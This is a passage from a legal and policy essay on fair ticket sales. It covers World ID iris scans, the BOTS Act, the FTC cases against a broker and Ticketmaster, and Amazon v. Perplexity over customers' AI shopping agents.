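Letting fans enter the draw with either a passport or a World ID would again allow those who have both to enter twice. If all 4,000 fans have passports and 400 of them also have a World ID, those 400 have about a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one ticket, compared with 23 per cent for the rest, so fans are again rewarded for having their irises scanned by an Orb. The venue could prevent this by asking Orb users for their passports too, but they may have chosen the Orb to avoid showing one.

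The alternative also has to be free of biometrics. Many online document checks use biometric data too, because they compare a selfie with the photograph on the document. In 2026 the British identity company Yoti withdrew its digital ID app from Spain after AEPD fined it 950,000 euros over biometric data. An appeal could bring the app back (Rijo, 2026, *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10*). Staff who look at passports at the door collect no biometric template.

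If buyers have a good alternative to the Orb, their consent to an iris scan is more credible, but the seller has less reason to use the Orb. If passports alone can enforce one ticket per person, they fare better under the AEPD's necessity test. The seller's best remaining argument is that some fans would rather have their eyes scanned by World than give a concert promoter their name. That preference is sensible, and a seller can respect it by offering the Orb as an option that brings no better price or chance of getting a ticket.

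## Anti-bot law and the right to send an agent

A fan who has proved she is one distinct person may still want an AI agent to do the buying. US federal law on ticket sales neither forbids this nor requires sellers to allow it. The law does forbid getting around the controls sellers use to ration tickets, whether with software or by hand.

### What the BOTS Act forbids

The BOTS Act, in full the U.S. Congress' *Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016*, has two main rules. The first is against circumvention, and a person breaks it if four things are true:

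- The ticket is for a concert, play, match or similar event that is open to the public, in a venue with room for more than 200 people, and the organiser advertises the event or sells its tickets across state lines.
- The seller has posted a limit on purchases, or rules about the order in which people may buy.
- The seller's website has a security measure or other technological control that enforces the limit or protects the order.
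- The person circumvents that control.

The second rule prohibits selling, or offering to sell, a ticket obtained in this way. It applies to sellers who took part in the circumvention, could have controlled it, or knew or should have known about it.

Neither rule mentions bots, despite the law's nickname. A person can break the first rule even if they stay within the ticket limit and resell nothing. The Act makes exceptions for security research and investigating violations, but none for people buying for their own use.

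The Act covers the invented venue with its 1,000 seats, but not a club that holds 150. It also does not cover trainers, consoles or visa appointments. Its definition of a ticket includes an entitlement to buy one, so a presale code like those Concert Kit gives verified fans probably counts. A reseller who collected codes under false names and offered them for sale could break the second rule before anyone had bought a seat.

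The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the Act. State attorneys general can also sue for an injunction or compensation on behalf of their residents. Fans can't sue under the Act, as the law firm Kelley Drye notes in *Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016*.

### Three buyers

Suppose the invented venue posts a limit of one ticket. It has a waiting room that puts buyers in order, and a puzzle that keeps software from flooding the waiting room.

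Maya's agent waits its turn and buys one ticket. It hasn't circumvented anything, so Maya hasn't broken the Act. That holds even if the venue's terms of use ban AI agents, because a contract term is not a technological control. The venue might have a breach-of-contract claim against her, but the FTC would have no case.

Another fan's agent also buys one ticket, but finds a web address that skips the waiting room. This looks like a violation, because the waiting room protects the posted order. It is less clear whether an agent that solves the puzzle breaks the rule, because the Act doesn't define "circumvent". The agent has arguably passed the check rather than gone round it, but the venue could answer that the puzzle was there to stop software. The Act's first rule doesn't require that the fan knew what her agent was doing, but the FTC can generally collect civil penalties only from people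 who knew, or should have known, that they were breaking such a rule. A company that built its agent to skip queues would be a more likely target than a fan who bought one ticket.

A reseller hires fifty people to buy tickets through 1,000 accounts under invented names. The reseller uses no bot, but each false account gets past the control that limits a person to one ticket, so the reseller probably breaks the first rule by buying the tickets and the second by selling them.

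The answer is less clear if the reseller rents claims from 1,000 real people with their own credentials. Every check works as the venue designed it, so the reseller can argue that it circumvented nothing. The FTC could reply that the reseller was the true buyer and used other people's names to get past the limit. That reply would be stronger if the venue posted a limit that includes tickets bought through other people and had its software check for payment cards or delivery addresses shared by several accounts. A reseller who used 1,000 different cards to hide the connection would then be evading a technological control.

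### A broker without bots

The FTC has tested in court whether the BOTS Act applies when a ticket broker uses hired people instead of bots. It alleges that Key Investment Group used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets for a single date of Taylor Swift's Eras Tour, an average of between five and six per account. The broker argued that the Act didn't apply to buying through thousands of Ticketmaster accounts if no bots were involved. In April 2026 a federal judge in Maryland rejected that argument and refused to dismiss the case, as Koenig (2026) reports in *FTC's BOTS Suit Survives Because Law Not Just About Bots*. At this stage a judge decides only whether the alleged facts would break the law, so the FTC still has to prove them.

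A personhood check achieves little when the purchase limit is generous. If each of those accounts had needed a different verified human, the broker would have had to find 49 people for that date, which a firm could manage with its employees and their relatives. With a limit of one ticket each, the broker would have needed 273 people.

### The case against Ticketmaster

The FTC and seven states have also sued Ticketmaster and its owner, Live Nation. According to Houghton (2026), in *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*, they accuse the company of ignoring brokers who used thousands of false accounts, giving brokers software to manage the tickets they resell, and collecting fees twice on the same ticket. Citing internal messages, the FTC alleges that executives chose to avoid stronger measures against bots. A separate claim concerns fees that buyers saw only at the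 end of checkout. In September a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit, and Ticketmaster must now hand over internal records.

Live Nation filed its answer in October, with a general denial and 16 defences. According to Houghton (2026), in *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act*, the company argues that Congress wrote the law to protect ticket sellers from scalpers, and that the FTC is trying to "flip the Act on its head". It also calls the words "circumvent" and "sell or offer to sell" too vague to apply to a ticketing platform. The second phrase matters a lot because, if running a resale site counts as offering to sell the tickets listed there, Ticketmaster could be liable for tickets it should have known brokers had obtained by circumvention.

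Live Nation warns that this would give ticket companies a reason to drop their purchase limits, because a company with no limits or controls can't be liable under the Act. The Act's text supports this, since without a control there is nothing to circumvent. But the FTC alleges that Live Nation knew about the brokers' accounts and profited from them, not just that its defences sometimes failed. A company that closed such accounts when it found them would face much less risk of liability.

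In its defence, Live Nation says Ticketmaster blocked nearly 260 million bot attempts a day in 2025. If that is an average for the whole year, Wall's higher figure for the last quarter implies only about 158 million a day in the other three quarters, well below his figure for 2024. Even an accurate count of blocked bots would be little evidence about the brokers whom the company allegedly let in.

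A win for the FTC would probably lead to more identity checks, because a company liable for what it should have known has a good reason to find out who owns each account.

### A bill that mentions automation

The *MAIN Event Ticketing Act* (2025), a bill before the U.S. Senate, would add a third rule to the BOTS Act. The amended version that the Commerce Committee reported in September 2025 would forbid anyone to use an application that performs automated tasks, or cause one to be used, to buy tickets by circumventing a control that enforces posted rules on the order of purchase.

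An ordinary shopping agent performs automated tasks to buy tickets, but it wouldn't break this rule unless it also circumvented a control. As introduced, the bill applied to automated purchases that circumvented the posted rules themselves, so a seller might have used it against an agent that ignored a written notice. The committee's amended text applies only if the agent gets past some technology.

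But the bill defines circumvention broadly enough to include "avoiding" a control. If the venue's filter turns away AI agents and Maya's agent gets in by presenting itself as an ordinary web browser, it has avoided the filter. Whether Maya has broken the rule then depends on the filter's purpose. If the venue uses it to stop software from jumping the queue, she may well have broken the rule, since she caused the agent to be used. If the venue only wants fans to see its advertisements, she hasn't. An agent that identified itself and left when the venue refused it would be safe in either case.

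The bill would also require ticket sellers to maintain controls that enforce their posted limits, adjust those controls as technology changes, and report any known circumvention to the FTC within 30 days of discovering it. It does not require them to exclude AI agents. But a seller could be penalized under the bill for letting in an abusive bot and not for mistakenly turning away a fan's agent, so cautious sellers would block both. The FTC would have to publish nonbinding guidance within a year, and could use it to explain how sellers can admit agents safely.

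These duties only partly answer Live Nation's warning, because they would require sellers to enforce the limits they post but would not require them to set limits.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading US case on customers' own agents concerns an ordinary shop, Amazon. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an Assistant that can shop from a user's Amazon account. Amazon told Perplexity before the release that its AI products had no permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law.

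On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of customers' accounts while the case continued. She found strong evidence that it entered them "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* quotes her. On this view, an agent needs the shop's consent as well as the customer's.

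The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned the order on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) and Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, set out the reasoning:

1. The federal law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, which means a person or an organisation. The Assistant is a tool, so it can't be the one who gains access.
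2. To access a computer is to enter it. The Assistant takes screenshots on the user's own machine and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions. The user's browser then contacts Amazon. Perplexity's servers never do.
3. The user therefore enters Amazon's computers with the help of a tool, and Perplexity does not enter them at all.

The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make criminals of ordinary people who use agents, as McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. They thought Amazon's evidence of harm was weak, since part of it was that the Assistant might not find a customer the best price. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes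 him and reports that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under two hacking laws on the evidence so far. They left open claims based on contract, negligence and other wrongs, and a footnote confirms that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the contradiction concerns how the Assistant reaches Amazon, it could undermine the second step of the court's reasoning.

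Meta's Muse may not get the same protection as Comet. It runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), so its requests presumably reach a shop from Meta's computers rather than the customer's. Cooley warns that a company whose servers contact a website directly may still be liable for hacking. Maya could give both agents the same instruction, and perhaps only one of their makers would be breaking the law. Her request takes one place in a ticket queue whichever computer it comes from, so this distinction is irrelevant to fairness there.

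### What terms of use can do

The August ruling doesn't give anyone a right to enter a shop with an agent. A seller can still block agents with software, as Amazon did with Muse, or ban them in its terms. Amazon's forbid "any use of data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools". According to Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping*, whether this covers Comet depends on the definition. Maya could reasonably say that her agent is buying something, not extracting data, so a seller who wants to exclude agents through its terms should name them there.

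Ticketmaster has used its terms of use against ticket software since at least 2007, when it sued RMG Technologies over a program that brokers used to buy scarce tickets, including some for Hannah Montana concerts, and won on several legal grounds. The law professor Eric Goldman, in comments added to McCarthy's article, says he has always understood that the brokers ran the program themselves, while RMG passed their requests through many internet addresses to avoid Ticketmaster's blocks. He wonders whether the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would now put all the blame on the brokers. He suggests that courts will look closely at what a software company does for its users and hold it responsible if it does too much. By that standard, a company that passes on a fan's single request is in a much better position than one that spreads a broker's requests over hundreds of addresses to disguise them.

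Contracts do little to stop resellers, though. A reseller with 1,000 fake names has made 1,000 agreements that are hard to enforce, and it loses little when the seller closes an account. Maya has one account in her real name, perhaps with other tickets in it. A ban on all agents would therefore deter her more than it would deter the resellers the venue presumably wanted to stop.

### Should customers have a right to delegate?

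A right to delegate would go further than the Ninth Circuit did. It would require a seller that deals with the public to accept from Maya's agent whatever it would accept from Maya, as long as the agent stayed within the authority she gave it and the seller's limits.

The main argument for a right to send an agent is that people have always shopped through others. A venue that sells a ticket to a man buying for his sister doesn't ask why she isn't there. Software offers the same help to people who have no one to ask, such as a nurse on shift or a blind fan. Letting sellers refuse agents for any reason would hurt the people who depend on them most.

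Sellers may also refuse agents for reasons their customers don't share. Amazon complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages. It earned 68 billion dollars from advertising last year, about a tenth of its revenue, and an agent that goes straight to the product skips the advertisements. Forbes suggested, according to TechSpot, that this income may be one of the main reasons for the block.

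Civil liberties groups supported Perplexity in the appeal, although the court was deciding how far hacking law reaches, not whether customers have a right to delegate. In *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), the foundation, Mozilla and others explained which work the browser does and which Perplexity's servers do, and the judges relied on that explanation. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the court to reject Amazon's broad interpretation of hacking law, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

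Amazon bases its case for control on a comparison with food delivery apps. It says an app that takes orders for restaurants should be open about doing so and should leave out any restaurant that declines. The comparison partly fits Meta, because one company decides how millions of people's agents behave. It fits an individual customer like Maya less well, because her agent is more like a friend who phones in her order, and restaurants don't usually ask such a friend to register as a delivery service.

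Amazon's more specific complaints are stronger. It says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' passwords. Meta says Muse can't see passwords, because they stay in secure storage. Both could be true, since Meta can store a password without showing it to the AI model. But a thief who broke into that storage could still get into Amazon accounts, and Amazon would have to deal with the consequences.

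These are good reasons to set conditions for agents. A seller could require an agent to identify itself, keep its request rate reasonable, and use a single-purchase delegation token instead of a password. They are much weaker reasons to refuse an agent that meets those conditions.

Amazon and Perplexity are stuck on the condition that agents identify themselves. Amazon wants them to, but an agent that does so is easy to block, so Perplexity has a good reason to decline. A duty to identify would be fairer if sellers could not then refuse an agent merely for being one, so a law that imposes the duty would do better to include a right to delegate. A law that creates the right would also do better to include the duty, because otherwise a seller could not slow down a faulty agent or find out who runs it.

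Goldman sees problems on each side and no easy answer. If every website can set up contractual barriers, ordinary people may break rules they have never read. Websites need the power to keep out attackers, but he expects them to claim more power than that requires.

### What scarcity changes

When Maya's agent gets a ticket in the hypothetical sale, another fan misses out, whereas other customers can still buy a kettle after her agent buys one. The other 3,999 fans therefore have an interest in how her agent buys, which gives the venue a reason to restrict it that an ordinary shop doesn't have.

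The case for banning agents depends on how tickets are sold, because fast agents can take every ticket in a first-come sale but have no advantage in a draw. A venue that sells first-come can fairly argue that agents put people who buy by hand at a disadvantage, but it could solve that problem by holding a draw, without excluding anyone. A ban also protects slower fans only if the venue can enforce it. Otherwise the tickets go to whoever has the best-disguised software, and professional resellers have more practice at disguising it than fans do.

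Traffic is a concern when a sale opens. If 4,000 agents check the page once a second for ten minutes, they send 2.4 million requests, ten times as many as 4,000 people refreshing every ten seconds. But the venue can ask agents to check once a minute, which reduces the total to 40,000, and block those that don't comply. In a draw, each agent needs to submit only one entry during the week.

Agents can also tie up seats while they wait for approval. If 500 agents each hold a seat for ten minutes and a fifth of the people they shop for then decline, 100 seats come back on sale after many fans have given up. The bots in the Garth Brooks sale did much the same harm on a larger scale. The venue could reasonably refuse to hold a seat for an agent that doesn't yet have authority to pay. A draw avoids this problem too, because the winners can approve the purchase afterwards.

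Scarcity also makes exclusion worse for the fan, who may not get a second chance to buy by hand. The venue therefore needs a better reason for excluding agents than Amazon does, and it has one only in some kinds of sale. It can justify keeping agents out of a first-come sale if it cannot tell whom they act for and announces the rule early enough for fans to make other plans. In a draw with one claim per person, scarcity is a reason to limit each fan to one entry, however she submits it.

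US law already treats ticket sellers differently from retailers like Amazon. If an agent skips a ticket queue, the FTC can bring a case against the person responsible under the BOTS Act, while Amazon has to rely on its contracts. But the Act protects only controls that enforce a purchase limit or an order of purchase. A venue that blocked agents from a week-long ticket draw would struggle to show that its filter enforces an order of purchase, because a draw has no such order.
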